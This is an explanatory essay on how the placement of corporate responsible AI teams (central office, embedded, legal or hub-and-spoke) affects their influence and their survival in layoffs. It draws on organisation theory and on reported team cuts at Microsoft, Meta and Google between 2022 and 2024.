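# Where responsible AI teams sit in a company, and how placement affects their influence and their survival in budget cuts

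## Where safety and ethics staff can sit, and how to measure their influence and survival

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) often employ people to find and reduce the harms their systems may cause. Some test models for biased or dangerous outputs, some write rules that product teams must follow, and some review products before release. Their teams go by many names, including AI ethics, AI safety, responsible innovation and AI governance. "Responsible AI function" is a convenient term for all of them.

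Safety and ethics staff can sit in a central office, among the product teams, or under the company's lawyers and compliance officers. The choice plausibly affects how much they can change products and what happens to them when the company cuts its budget. No study has tested either effect directly. The evidence comes from organisation theory, records of layoffs, interviews with practitioners, and the history of comparable functions such as privacy and security. It is easy to misread unless "placement", "influence" and "survival" are clearly defined.

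Responsible AI work is spread across many departments. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who did this work at 19 organisations. Six worked in product management, four in engineering, four in policy, three in legal departments and three in machine-learning research. The other six worked in strategy, human resources, or marketing and sales. The researchers recruited through personal referrals, so these counts don't measure how common each placement is.

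### The placements

A central office is one team that serves the whole company from outside any product group. Embedded staff belong to a product, engineering or research team and answer to its manager. In a legal or compliance placement, the team answers to the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer), the head of compliance or a policy division. These categories can overlap, since an ethics office under the general counsel may serve the whole company. The reporting line (the chain of managers who set a team's budget, pay and priorities) determines the category, so that office counts as a legal placement.

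A hypothetical company of 10,000 people sells recruitment software. One product group has built a tool that ranks job applicants, and the product director wants to release it in six weeks. The tool marks applicants down for a long break from work, which will hurt many parents and people who have been ill.

If the company has a central office, its reviewers learn of the tool when the product manager files a request for review. By then the design is settled and the sales team has promised customers a date. The product manager may also never file a request. In interviews for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), some product managers, usually at larger and more specialised organisations, said they believed other teams were already looking after responsible use. A reviewer who does hear of the tool can object without much fear for her pay, because the product director does not control the corporate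 budget that funds her salary.

The powers of her office determine whether her objection is binding, and those powers vary widely. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes central governance teams at technology and consulting firms that decide which AI ideas the company should pursue. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes organisations where central teams often supply toolkits, templates and training without requiring anyone to use them. A reviewer in such a team has to persuade the product director or an executive senior to both of them.

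An embedded analyst would have seen the problem months earlier, in the first prototype. She might fix it by changing the training data before anyone outside the team knew, and this kind of influence leaves hardly any record. But if the director refuses, she has no obvious person to appeal to, because the director decides on the launch, her pay and how she spends her time.

In the legal version, the company's lawyers hear of the tool when the product team needs a customer contract or when a law requires a written assessment. Their objection carries weight if the ranking may break discrimination law, because the director, or more likely the chief executive, must knowingly accept a legal risk to overrule them. It carries much less weight if the harm is lawful. The director has no control over the objector's salary, because the legal department pays it. This separation protects the lawyers but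 can also keep them uninformed. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), practitioners said that compliance teams were often disconnected from operations, which limited their oversight, and that some departments saw compliance as an administrative chore for somebody else.

Many of these trade-offs lead companies to a hub-and-spoke hybrid, in which a small central office sets rules and embedded staff apply them. In the imagined company, the embedded analyst spots the ranking problem early and tries to fix it. If the director refuses, the analyst takes the case to the central office, whose rules may require a review of any tool that affects people's jobs. If the two sides still disagree, a senior committee decides. The analyst's salary comes from the product group, and the reviewer's comes from the central budget.

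Microsoft calls its own arrangement "hub-and-spoke". Its training material describes an Office of Responsible AI that sets company-wide rules and reviews sensitive cases, and a senior leadership team that makes the final decision on the most significant ones. Leaders of engineering and field teams nominate employees as the spokes, or "Responsible AI Champs", who advise colleagues on top of their full-time jobs. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes much the same structure, with a council of corporate vice presidents above division-level leaders and champions in the product groups. The hybrid's weak point is that a champion who escalates a case may have to bypass the manager who nominated her.

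### Reporting line, desk and budget

An organisation chart mainly shows who reports to whom. Where people work day to day and whose budget pays for their posts can matter as much.

Suppose the analyst spends four days a week with the product team but reports to the head of the central office, who writes her performance review. She hears about the ranking tool early and can object without risking her rating. Now suppose her place on the organization chart stays the same, but the product group reimburses the central office for her salary. The product group's director cannot dismiss her, but can decline to fund her salary next year, leaving the central office without money for her post.

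Microsoft's champions are close to the opposite case. They promote the central office's rules, but their main job, and presumably their salary, stays with an engineering or field team. So when a company announces that it has "embedded" its ethics staff, it is useful to ask whether it moved only their desks, which brings them closer to the product, or also their reporting line, which puts the product director in charge of their careers.

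### Influence

Influence is how far a function changes what the company builds or releases. To gauge it, an outsider can check whether product teams consult the function early, whether they act on its findings, and whether it can delay a launch. Practitioners care about the power to delay. One recommendation from a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine-learning conference was that people at different levels of a company should be able to veto. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, also calls for explicit decision authority.

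Consultation is the easiest part of influence to count. Microsoft reports more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses" between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Those figures show that product teams consult the reviewers a great deal, but not how often a review changed the product. A record of what happened after each review would be better evidence. According to *Aether Committee Microsoft*, a history of the company's advisory committee on AI ethics, reviews of sensitive uses led Microsoft to decline some customer projects and limit others. Dividing the number of refusals and limits by the number of reviews would give a reasonable first measure of influence.

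It would still miss things. A year with no blocked launches might mean that product teams ignored the reviewers, or that embedded analysts fixed every serious problem at the prototype stage. Only someone who knows what the products looked like before the responsible AI staff got involved can tell which happened.

### Survival

"Survival" can refer to a team, its people or its duty. The team survives if it still exists, its people survive if they keep jobs anywhere in the company, and its duty survives if somebody is still assigned to find and reduce harms. One can outlast the others. A company may dismiss its whole ethics team but still have to produce risk assessments required by law, so the duty passes to the remaining staff. Such a written obligation is called a mandate, and it can come from a law, a regulator's order or the company's own policy. Conversely, a team may keep its name and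 all its members while its manager gives them different work.

News that a company has "disbanded" or "cut" a team seldom makes clear whether the staff were dismissed or reassigned. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes cases of both. Twitter and Amazon's streaming service Twitch dismissed their ethical AI teams. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of around two dozen people, but said that most of them were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams. Microsoft dismissed some members of its ethics and society team and reassigned others.

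Work can also continue under a new name. In 2019, several functions of the Aether Committee, Microsoft's advisory body, moved to the new Office of Responsible AI. The committee carried on, but if it had closed that year, readers would have learned almost nothing about the work from an accurate headline about the closure.

Transfers are the hardest cases to judge. A former ethics researcher on a product team may be doing the same job with better access to the product, or ordinary design work. The company will usually describe the move the same way in both cases, so judging it means checking the person's tasks a year later.

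### The relative cut

When a company lays off staff everywhere, its responsible AI function can lose people even if managers did not single it out. The relative cut accounts for this by dividing the share of the function's posts that the company cut by the share it cut across its whole workforce. A value of 1 means the function lost the same share as the company overall, and a value of 2 means it lost twice that share.

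Suppose the imagined company of 10,000 people dismisses 1,000, or 10%. Its central office has 20 staff and loses 8, or 40%. The office's relative cut is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. But the company also has 60 embedded safety and ethics staff, 4 of whom lose their jobs, and 120 part-time champions, 8 of whom lose theirs.

| Who counts as the function | Posts before | Posts cut | Share cut | Relative cut |
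|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central office only | 20 | 8 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Central office and embedded staff | 80 | 12 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Central office, embedded staff and champions | 200 | 20 | 10% | 1.0 |

Every row describes the same layoffs. A critic could report that the company cut its ethics staff at four times the average rate, and its press office could reply, just as accurately, that those staff fared no worse than anyone else.

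The gap between a narrow and a broad count is just as wide in real companies. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, wrote that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Official counts also miss volunteers. Of the 26 practitioners in the study by Rakova and colleagues, 11 did their responsible AI work voluntarily, outside their formal jobs. If one of them leaves, the company loses some of its responsible AI work, but no responsible AI team gets smaller.

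The relative cut also depends on whether transfers are counted. If 5 of the 8 people from the central office had moved to other teams instead of losing their jobs, counting only dismissals would give 3 out of 20, or 15%, and a relative cut of 1.5 instead of 4.

In a small team, losing a single post changes the relative cut a lot; in the 20-person office, each post lost adds 0.5. The highest possible relative cut also depends on the size of the company's layoffs, because no function can lose more than all of its posts. Fortune (2023) put Microsoft's layoffs of January 2023 at about 10,000 people, or 5% of the workforce. Closing a whole team gives a relative cut of 20 in a company that cuts 5% of its staff, but only 2 in a company that cuts half. Relative cuts from companies with very different layoffs should therefore not be ranked together.

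### The downturn of 2022 to 2024

Many of the best-known closures of AI ethics teams happened during a long run of layoffs across the technology industry. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce. Its *December 2023 Challenger Report* (2024) lists 97,171 technology job cuts for 2022 and 168,032 for 2023, just short of the sector's 2001 record. *Job Cuts Rise 5.5% Over Last Year; 38,792 in December 2024* (2025) lists 133,988 for 2024.

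Totals differ between trackers. Layoffs.fyi, which tracks technology layoffs worldwide, recorded more than 260,000 for 2023. It draws on media reports and company announcements, and Fortune (2023) described its data as inexact. Either source can show the general course of the downturn, provided the two aren't mixed in one series.

Over-hiring was a major cause of the layoffs. Demand for online services jumped during the pandemic, borrowing was cheap, and companies recruited as if both would last. When Google cut about 12,000 roles in January 2023, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *A difficult decision to set us up for the future* that the company had "hired for a different economic reality". fDi Intelligence calculated that the ten companies with the largest announced reductions had added about 875,000 employees since 2019 and cut roughly 90,000. Executives also blamed high inflation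 and weak consumer demand, and interest rates had climbed from near zero to about 5.5%.

By January 2024 these explanations were less convincing. Inflation had halved in a year, and Allyn (2024), in *Nearly 25,000 tech workers were laid off*, noted that the major technology companies making new cuts were highly profitable. The business scholars Allyn interviewed attributed much of the cutting to imitation. They said investors had rewarded earlier layoffs with higher share prices, and boards asked why their own company was not doing the same. *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Layoffs.fyi counted 122,606 layoffs in 2025 and 123,305 in 2026 by the start of September. It links the latest round to companies' adoption of AI and their heavy spending on it.

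A layoff is weak evidence that a company was short of money, and a company can close a team without a layoff. A new executive may reorganise a division, the head of the team may leave without a replacement, or managers may want the posts for something else. If the company cuts nobody elsewhere, the relative cut is no help, because it reflects only how small the team is compared with the company. In a company of 10,000, closing a 20-person team gives 100% divided by 0.2%, or 500, and cutting a single post from that team gives 5% divided by 0.01%, which is also 500.

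The function's share of all staff is then the better figure to follow. If a company grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 while its safety team grows from 20 to 30, the team's share falls from 2% to 1%. No layoff tracker will list the company, because nobody has lost a job, but each member of the safety team now has twice as many colleagues' work to check.

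## What organisation theory predicts about influence and budget cuts

Staff numbers can show that a company cut its safety team harder than the rest, but not why managers chose that team. Since the 1960s, organisation theorists have studied why some departments have influence and keep their budgets when others in the same organisation don't. One theory is that a department is safe when other departments depend on it. Another is that it is safe when outsiders expect the organisation to have it, whether or not it achieves anything. This research covered breweries, universities and personnel offices, so applying it to AI companies takes some inference.

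### Power from other departments' dependence

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) argued in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* that a department's power comes from its place in the division of labour. A powerful department copes with uncertainty, meaning that it handles events other departments can't predict, such as a machine breakdown or a fall in sales, well enough for them to keep working. It is also hard to replace and central, meaning that many other departments would soon suffer if it stopped. Together these give it control of "strategic contingencies", the things other departments' work depends on.

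Suppose the biggest customers of the imagined company with the applicant-ranking tool refuse to buy without a bias audit, and the sales director can't tell which products will pass. Analysts who can predict the result, and fix a product that would fail, remove an uncertainty the sales director faces every quarter. If nobody else can run the audit and no product ships without one, the analysts should have considerable power, even if they report to a junior manager.

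If customers never ask about bias, applicants who took time off to raise children are harmed just as much, but no department needs the analysts' help to do its own work. On this theory, a team gains no power from a harm, however large, until it becomes a problem for someone else in the company.

A team can also lose its position by doing its job well. Once analysts turn their method into a checklist or an automated test, any engineer can run it, and the analysts become easier to replace. The sales director never hears about the problems they fix at the prototype stage, and so may conclude there was little to worry about.

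In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a short 1989 recollection, Hickson traced the idea to a textbook footnote about the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had suggested that power goes to people who control areas of uncertainty. Hickson's team tested their version in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which suited them because every site had the same few, easily understood departments. Hickson remembered the results as clear and thought the team's paper had become popular because it put "the intuitively obvious" into a usable form.

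Later studies give strategic contingencies theory patchier support. *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* (1981) found that executives had high power if they coped with the main demand of their industry, but this finding is about individuals rather than departments. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power* (1990), Saunders questioned 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory, in which the effect of the other factors on power depends on control of the contingencies.

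Clegg made a more basic objection in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*. John Child had criticised related theories for neglecting the processes through which people use power, and Clegg argued that the idea of a strategic contingency did not answer that kind of criticism. This matters for responsible AI teams because someone has to decide which uncertainties count. If executives treat a late launch as an emergency and a biased ranking as a public relations issue, they have largely decided which department will be powerful before any department tries to cope with either problem.

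### Budgets in good years and lean years

Universities offered a better test of the link between power and money, because researchers can compare how much a department teaches with its budget. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik studied 29 departments at the University of Illinois over 13 years and published two papers on them in 1974. They tried to explain each department's share of the general funds, which administrators could distribute more freely than money given for a fixed purpose.

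They measured power in two ways. They asked department heads to rate the power of every department, including their own, on an eight-point scale, defining power as the ability to move decisions towards what the department wanted. They also counted each department's seats on university committees. The two measures agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.62 between the ratings and the various committee counts, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

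Pfeffer and Salancik found that teaching load affected departments' budgets. But after they allowed for teaching load, departments with more committee seats, whether counted on the research board alone or across all committees, still received a larger share of the money. They also found that the more powerful a department was, the less closely its budget and teaching staff followed its workload and student demand. It is less certain that power caused the larger budgets, because a rich department has more professors to put on committees, and a department head who rates another department as powerful may be judging by its budget.

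In the companion paper, they examined where departments' power came from. A department's rated power correlated at 0.76 with the share of its faculty paid from restricted funds, such as outside grants and contracts, but at only 0.14 with the amount of undergraduate teaching it did. The work of most AI ethics teams is more like undergraduate teaching, since it may be necessary but brings in no money that anyone can trace to the team.

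They also expected power to matter most when a resource was scarce and nearly every department needed it. Department heads ranked university graduate fellowships as both the scarcest and the most critical of seven resources. A department's success in getting them correlated at 0.58 with its rated power, compared with 0.15 for faculty summer fellowships, which the heads considered much less critical. Controlling for objective criteria reduced the 0.58 to 0.25, so those criteria accounted for much of the apparent effect of power.

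Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, compared good and lean years for 30 budgetary units at the University of Minnesota from 1964 to 1975, counting 1971 to 1974 as lean. They tried to predict the part of each unit's budget increase that the university could decide for itself. In good years the best predictors were the unit's previous budget and its workload. In lean years workload had no significant effect, and the strongest predictor was whether the unit had an external advisory board. The board's standardised coefficient, which can be compared with those of other predictors, was 0.41 in lean years and 0.14 in good ones.

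Committee seats had mattered at Illinois, but they didn't help Minnesota units in the lean years. Size didn't help either, since units with larger previous budgets received smaller increases. If AI companies behave at all like this, a safety team's most useful allies in a year of layoffs are outside the company, perhaps a regulator or a large customer.

Pfeffer and Moore (1980) repeated the Illinois design on two University of California campuses and found that power had stronger effects on the campus that was shorter of money. Chaffee (1981) studied 38 departments at Stanford over ten years and found a weaker effect of power than at Illinois. Stanford's provost judged budget requests against explicit criteria, which may have left less room for politics, though evidence from one university isn't enough to establish that.

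This evidence is weak in one respect, because the university departments were competing over shares of a budget and were in little danger of closure. In another respect, the theory should fit layoffs at a technology company better than it fits university budgets. Pfeffer (1977) argued that power affects a decision most when the resource is scarce and important, and when the people deciding have discretion, face uncertainty and meet in private. All of these conditions hold when a few executives draw up a layoff list. Those executives probably include the heads of the large product groups but not the head of AI ethics.

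A department can also keep its power after the reasons for it have gone. Salancik and Pfeffer argued in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* that political struggle helps to align an organisation with its real problems, while power that has settled into formal authority and regulations tends to shield the organisation from them. An established legal department might therefore keep its budget after the danger it once handled has passed, while a new team handling a new danger lacks that established authority.

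### Offices that last without changing much

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, posts and policies) from the work people there do. They argued that organisations adopt many structures because courts, investors, professions and the public think any responsible organisation should have them. They called these beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work. In one of their examples, once laws and public opinion treat safety as a matter for specialists, a company without a safety department looks negligent. No-smoking signs also protect a company from looking negligent, whether or not anyone enforces them.

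A company's formal structure can get in the way of its work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and following them takes time and money. Inspecting the work closely would only document the mismatch. Managers therefore keep the structure but let daily work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, Meyer and Rowan wrote, "treat, not cure, patients". A company that counted its ethics reviews but didn't record what they changed would be doing something similar.

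Meyer and Rowan didn't regard this as fraud. They thought committed staff often make things work informally behind the official structure, and they took no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good.

Their claim about survival is also easy to over-apply, because they argued that organisations with the expected structures survive better and said much less about the departments themselves. They did suggest that a department gains internal power when it does well on outside measures of worth, such as prizes and endorsements. But outsiders who only check whether an ethics office exists won't notice if it loses half its staff, so decoupling may keep the office open without protecting the jobs in it.

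Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), an introduction to the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work, lists three conditions under which law tends to produce offices of this kind: the law is ambiguous, it constrains an organisation's procedures, and its enforcement is weak. The conditions come from a 1992 article on American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act made discrimination illegal without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide for themselves how to comply. Many created new offices and posts. When one employer's arrangement survived a legal challenge, or never attracted one, others were likely to copy it.

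In a 1999 article, Edelman and two co-authors examined employers' internal procedures for handling employees' discrimination complaints. Judges sometimes accepted the existence of such a procedure as evidence that the employer had made a reasonable effort, however little it did to reduce discrimination. In other cases they held the employer liable despite the procedure. Ari Waldman has since made a similar argument about corporate privacy programmes.

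The evidence that such offices spread is stronger than the evidence that they achieve little. In a 1990s grant abstract, Edelman noted that earlier studies revealed little about how these structures shaped an organisation's internal legal culture. Later studies of diversity staff tried to fill that gap.

There is good historical evidence that the offices can last. *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (Kelly and Dobbin, 1998) follows employers' antidiscrimination programmes from 1961 to 1996. In the 1970s, active federal enforcement led employers to hire specialists, who built the programmes. The Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, but the programmes survived because the specialists had become a constituency for them inside the companies. According to *The Paradox of a Weak State*, human resources experts also changed their argument for diversity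 training, saying that it was meant to increase productivity and was not an affirmative action measure.

The programmes therefore outlived the pressure that created them, partly by acquiring a new purpose. An AI ethics team could survive the same way by presenting itself as a product quality team. Its members would keep their jobs, but after a few years it might be unclear whether anyone was still responsible for looking for harms.

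### Access and independence

The imagined company's embedded analyst has the access to hear of problems early, but is less independent than the central reviewer, who can object more safely.

The analyst can go easy on her own team without being dishonest or afraid for her job. Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande studied the personnel officers who handle discrimination complaints inside companies. *From the Editor*, a journal introduction to their research, reports that the officers saw fair resolution as the goal of compliance, but that their role was to resolve conflicts in a way that fitted their position in the organisation. An embedded AI analyst may likewise come to see a serious problem as a bug to fix in the next release, because everyone around her does.

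In a hypothetical example, an embedded analyst finds 90% of serious problems but pursues only half of those, because the rest would delay a launch. She therefore pursues 45% of all serious problems (0.9 × 0.5). A central reviewer who hears of half the problems and pursues 90% of them also reaches 45%. If the company starts paying the analyst from the central budget and she then pursues 80% of what she finds, her total rises to 72%.

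But engineers may treat her as an inspector and tell her less. If she then finds only 60% of the problems, the total falls to 48%, and the reform achieves almost nothing. The case for separate pay depends on how much of her access comes from where she sits and how much from her colleagues' trust. The calculation also leaves out whether anyone has to act on her objections.

### Predictions for each placement

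Together, these arguments suggest the following pattern. None of the theorists made these predictions about AI companies, and the hub-and-spoke row is the most speculative.

| Placement | Influence | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Central office | Late and advisory, unless launches need its approval | The team is exposed in lean years unless it has outside backing; a smaller office may keep the name |
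| Embedded staff | Early and frequent on details, weak when a fix would delay a launch | People who also do product work tend to keep their jobs; the duty can lapse unnoticed |
| Legal or compliance | Strong where law is clear and enforced, weak on lawful harms | The team and the duty are the safest of all, though the work may shrink to paperwork |
| Hub and spoke | Early warning plus a route of appeal, if the hub can overrule a product director | The hub is small and easy to cut; the spokes keep their jobs but may drop the duty once it has gone |

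The theories disagree most about whether influence protects a team. Hickson and the university researchers give reasons to think it does, because other departments defend a unit they need. Meyer and Rowan's argument allows that a team with little influence may be safer, because product directors have no reason to want to remove an office that never interferes with a launch. The best test is a central office with a real veto. If other departments' dependence protects a team, the veto should make the office safer, unless product directors would rather abolish the veto than live with it.

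Legal teams are a poor test of the two views, because both predict that these teams will survive. A fall in legal pressure provides a better test. If power comes from coping with a current uncertainty, as the dependence view holds, a compliance team should lose staff soon after regulators stop enforcing the rule. The history of antidiscrimination programmes counts against that prediction. Defenders of the dependence view could reply that established power fades slowly, as Salancik and Pfeffer suggested, but they would then have to say in advance how long the delay should be.

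The dependence view would be less plausible if layoffs regularly cut as large a share of posts from teams whose approval product groups had needed as from teams that had only given advice. The decoupling account would be less plausible if companies under the same outside pressure kept the offices that changed products and closed the ones that didn't, or if they routinely checked what their offices achieved. The access argument would be doubtful if analysts paid by a product group delayed launches as often as outside reviewers who knew of equally serious problems.

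Any such test has to measure power before the cut, because it is very easy to assume afterwards that a team survived because it was central. A researcher could adapt the Illinois method by asking product managers to rate the power of every review team, counting each team's seats on the committees that approve launches, and then recording which teams survive the next round of layoffs.

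## Which AI ethics teams were cut between 2022 and 2024

The record of AI ethics team cuts from 2022 to 2024 consists mostly of press reports, one leaked recording and the companies' own statements. It covers six cuts or break-ups, at Microsoft, Meta, Google, Twitter and Twitch. Twitter and Twitch dismissed their teams, while Microsoft, Meta and Google mostly moved people to other jobs. Nobody rated the teams' power before the layoffs, so the record can't show which predictions are right.

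### Microsoft's two teams

Microsoft is the most useful case because it closed its ethics and society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI. The office wrote the company's AI principles, and the ethics and society team helped designers and engineers apply them to particular products. A former member of the team said that product staff often couldn't see how to do this themselves. The team also wrote rules for areas that had none. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

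In October 2022 a reorganisation left the team with about seven people, and most of the others moved to jobs elsewhere in Microsoft. In a recorded meeting, John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, attributed the change to strong pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. One employee asked him to reconsider. He refused, but said the team was "evolving" rather than disappearing, and that the "central hub" was passing its work to the product teams. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

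Microsoft presented the closure as part of a longer shift towards product teams. A spokesperson said the company had spent six years adding people to product teams to apply its AI principles, and had also expanded the Office of Responsible AI (Meyer, *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, 2023). In May the company announced that it would hire more responsible AI staff (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'*, 2023).

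A shortage of money is therefore a poor explanation. The last seven posts were also less than a thousandth of the 10,000 jobs that Microsoft was cutting. The hurry to release products explains the closure better. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, so a team that might delay a launch could look expensive. In terms of strategic contingencies theory, executives worried most about falling behind competitors, which an ethics team could do little to prevent. Support at the top didn't save the team either. Scott, whose pressure Montgomery had cited, also oversaw the company's Responsible AI Council with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith.

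The surviving office's reporting line is harder to establish. In a June 2021 memo to the legal department, Smith (2021) announced that "the teams for responsible AI" were moving into Privacy and Regulatory Affairs, a group within that department. Smith expected a wave of new technology laws and promised the group substantial investment to deal with them. The memo doesn't name the Office of Responsible AI, but the office was very probably among the teams that moved. Its head, Natasha Crampton, had been lead counsel to Microsoft's advisory committee on AI ethics, according to UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton*.

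Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated company page, instead states that the office "reports into" the board of directors. Both accounts could be true, since an office can brief the board while the legal department sets its budget and pay. The office therefore probably sat in the legal department when the ethics team closed, though the memo was more than 20 months old by then.

The team Microsoft closed could be classified as either central or embedded. It advised product groups across the company, and its vice president called it a hub, which suggests a central office. But it resembled embedded staff in that it belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation, so the executive who decided its future was also under orders to release products quickly.

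The lesson depends on whether Microsoft's ethics team is classified as central or embedded. If it was central, Microsoft closed a central office while keeping a legal one and, by its own account, adding embedded staff, so an ethics researcher who wanted a secure job should have joined a product team. If it was embedded, Microsoft closed the group that answered to engineering and kept the one that didn't, so the same researcher should have stayed out of engineering. The only finding that holds under both classifications is that the legal office survived, and that may have had less to do with its placement than with its work. The legal office set company-wide rules and reviewed sensitive uses, while the ethics team gave advice that a product group in a hurry could do without.

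The size of the cut depends just as heavily on which staff are counted. If only the last seven people are counted, the team lost 100% of its staff, 20 times the 5% cut that Fortune reported for Microsoft's whole workforce. Adding those seven posts to Crampton's counts from May 2023 (129 full-time staff and nearly 350 people in all) gives a rough estimate of staffing before the closure.

| Who counts as the function | Posts before | Posts cut | Share cut | Relative cut |
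|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and society after October 2022 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 20 |
| Ethics and society at its 2020 size | 30 | 7 | 23% | 4.7 |
| All full-time responsible AI staff | 136 | 7 | 5.1% | 1.0 |
| All responsible AI staff, including part-time | 357 | 7 | 2.0% | 0.4 |

The bottom two rows rest on the assumption that Microsoft neither hired nor dismissed any other responsible AI staff between March and May, which is unlikely to be exactly true. They also depend on Microsoft's own definition of who works on responsible AI. The table leaves out the October 2022 transfers, which removed far more people from the team than the layoff did.

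One of the team's last projects concerned Bing Image Creator, a tool Microsoft was preparing in 2022 that uses OpenAI's DALL-E to turn text into pictures. Testers found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team's researchers warned in a memo that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and building a marketplace where people who searched for an artist could buy that artist's work.

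Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before releasing the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both statements can be true if the company made smaller changes. The team had early enough access to find the problem before release, but it had no evident power to delay the launch. The researchers presented harm to artists as a risk to the brand to try to make it a problem for someone else in the company, a tactic that follows from strategic contingencies theory. The team lost most of its members in the same month that the tool came out.

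Microsoft planned for product teams to continue the work without the hub. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology whom Meyer consulted, doubted that this would be stable for long without a central team.

### Meta's two teams

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. It too said it wanted ethics work done closer to its products. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set up the team in 2018 to help product groups find potential harms to society (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The team included engineers and people with backgrounds in civil rights and ethics, who advised product teams, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*. Because the team worked across Meta's products, it was probably a central office.

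At least some of the team's advice concerned specific features. PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies'* repeats an example from the Wall Street Journal, in which the team advised Facebook Dating against letting users filter people by race. This was a good time to consult the team, because such a filter is much easier to leave out of a design than to remove once people use it.

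Meta said it preferred separate teams for specific issues to one general team, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*. Money may have mattered more at Meta than at Microsoft. Meta had just announced its first fall in revenue since going public, its share price had more than halved since January, and in July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said teams would shrink. Meta expected to find new roles for most of the team's two dozen members but didn't guarantee everyone a job.

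Two months later, Meta cut 11,000 jobs, or 13% of its workforce, according to VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter*. If 13% is the base rate, closing the whole unit was a cut 7.7 times as deep. In March 2023, Meta told Bove that most of the unit's 24 members were still at the company, so at most 11 of them, or 46%, had left. That share is between 0 and 3.5 times the company-wide rate. It is unclear what happened to the unit's responsibilities.

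The November layoffs also removed all of Probability, a 50-person research group that built machine-learning tools for Meta's other engineers and did not work on ethics. A former member told VentureBeat that its work was separate from everyday software production and aimed to make other teams more efficient. Its relative cut was also 7.7. Serving other teams without owning a product may have put a team at as much risk as working on ethics, and coverage of the ethics layoffs rarely includes a comparison that could separate the two explanations. One research group is a weak control, but its removal counts against the idea that Meta singled out its ethicists.

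Meta's Responsible AI team was a separate unit and lasted longer. It began in the company's central AI organisation, which Meta broke up in June 2022. In the announcement (Meta, 2022), chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth wrote that centralisation had made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) described the change as moving more AI work into product teams. The Responsible AI staff joined a team called Social Impact rather than a product team, while the engineers who worked on recommendations and advertising went to product engineering.

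Meta's responsible AI team grew from 30 people in 2020 to nearly 40, then shrank to about 25 in 2023, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which draws on reporting by Insider. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* confirms that Meta laid off some of the members in 2023. Meta had announced another 10,000 job cuts that March. If it carried out all of them, the two rounds came to about 25% of the original workforce. The team shrank by about 38% from its peak, or about 1.5 times the company-wide cut. Some of the roughly 15 people who left the team may have resigned or moved, so the figure for dismissals alone could be lower.

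The team's work also shifted towards compliance. An insider described its new purpose as making sure that Meta didn't break any laws "or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had led Meta's AI organisation, found the shift reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it. If outside legal pressure protects a team, the change should have made this one safer.

In November 2023 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Meta was breaking up its responsible AI team and sending most of its members to the generative AI group. Others went to AI infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*. A Meta spokesperson said the aim was to bring staff closer to the development of core products. The team had taken on compliance work but, as far as anyone has reported, had not joined the legal department. If legal placements are safer, the protection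 may come from the reporting line or a specific legal duty, and doing legal work may not be enough.

### Google's review team

Google's Responsible Innovation team (separate from Meta's team of the same name) reviewed projects against the company's AI Principles, a public list of aims and prohibited uses. During 2022 Google expanded the team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) called this a "milestone moment" that would centralise governance across its products. The team also had help from trained volunteers outside the team, who could spend up to a fifth of their working hours advising on the principles. Their number grew from 75 to 423 in a year.

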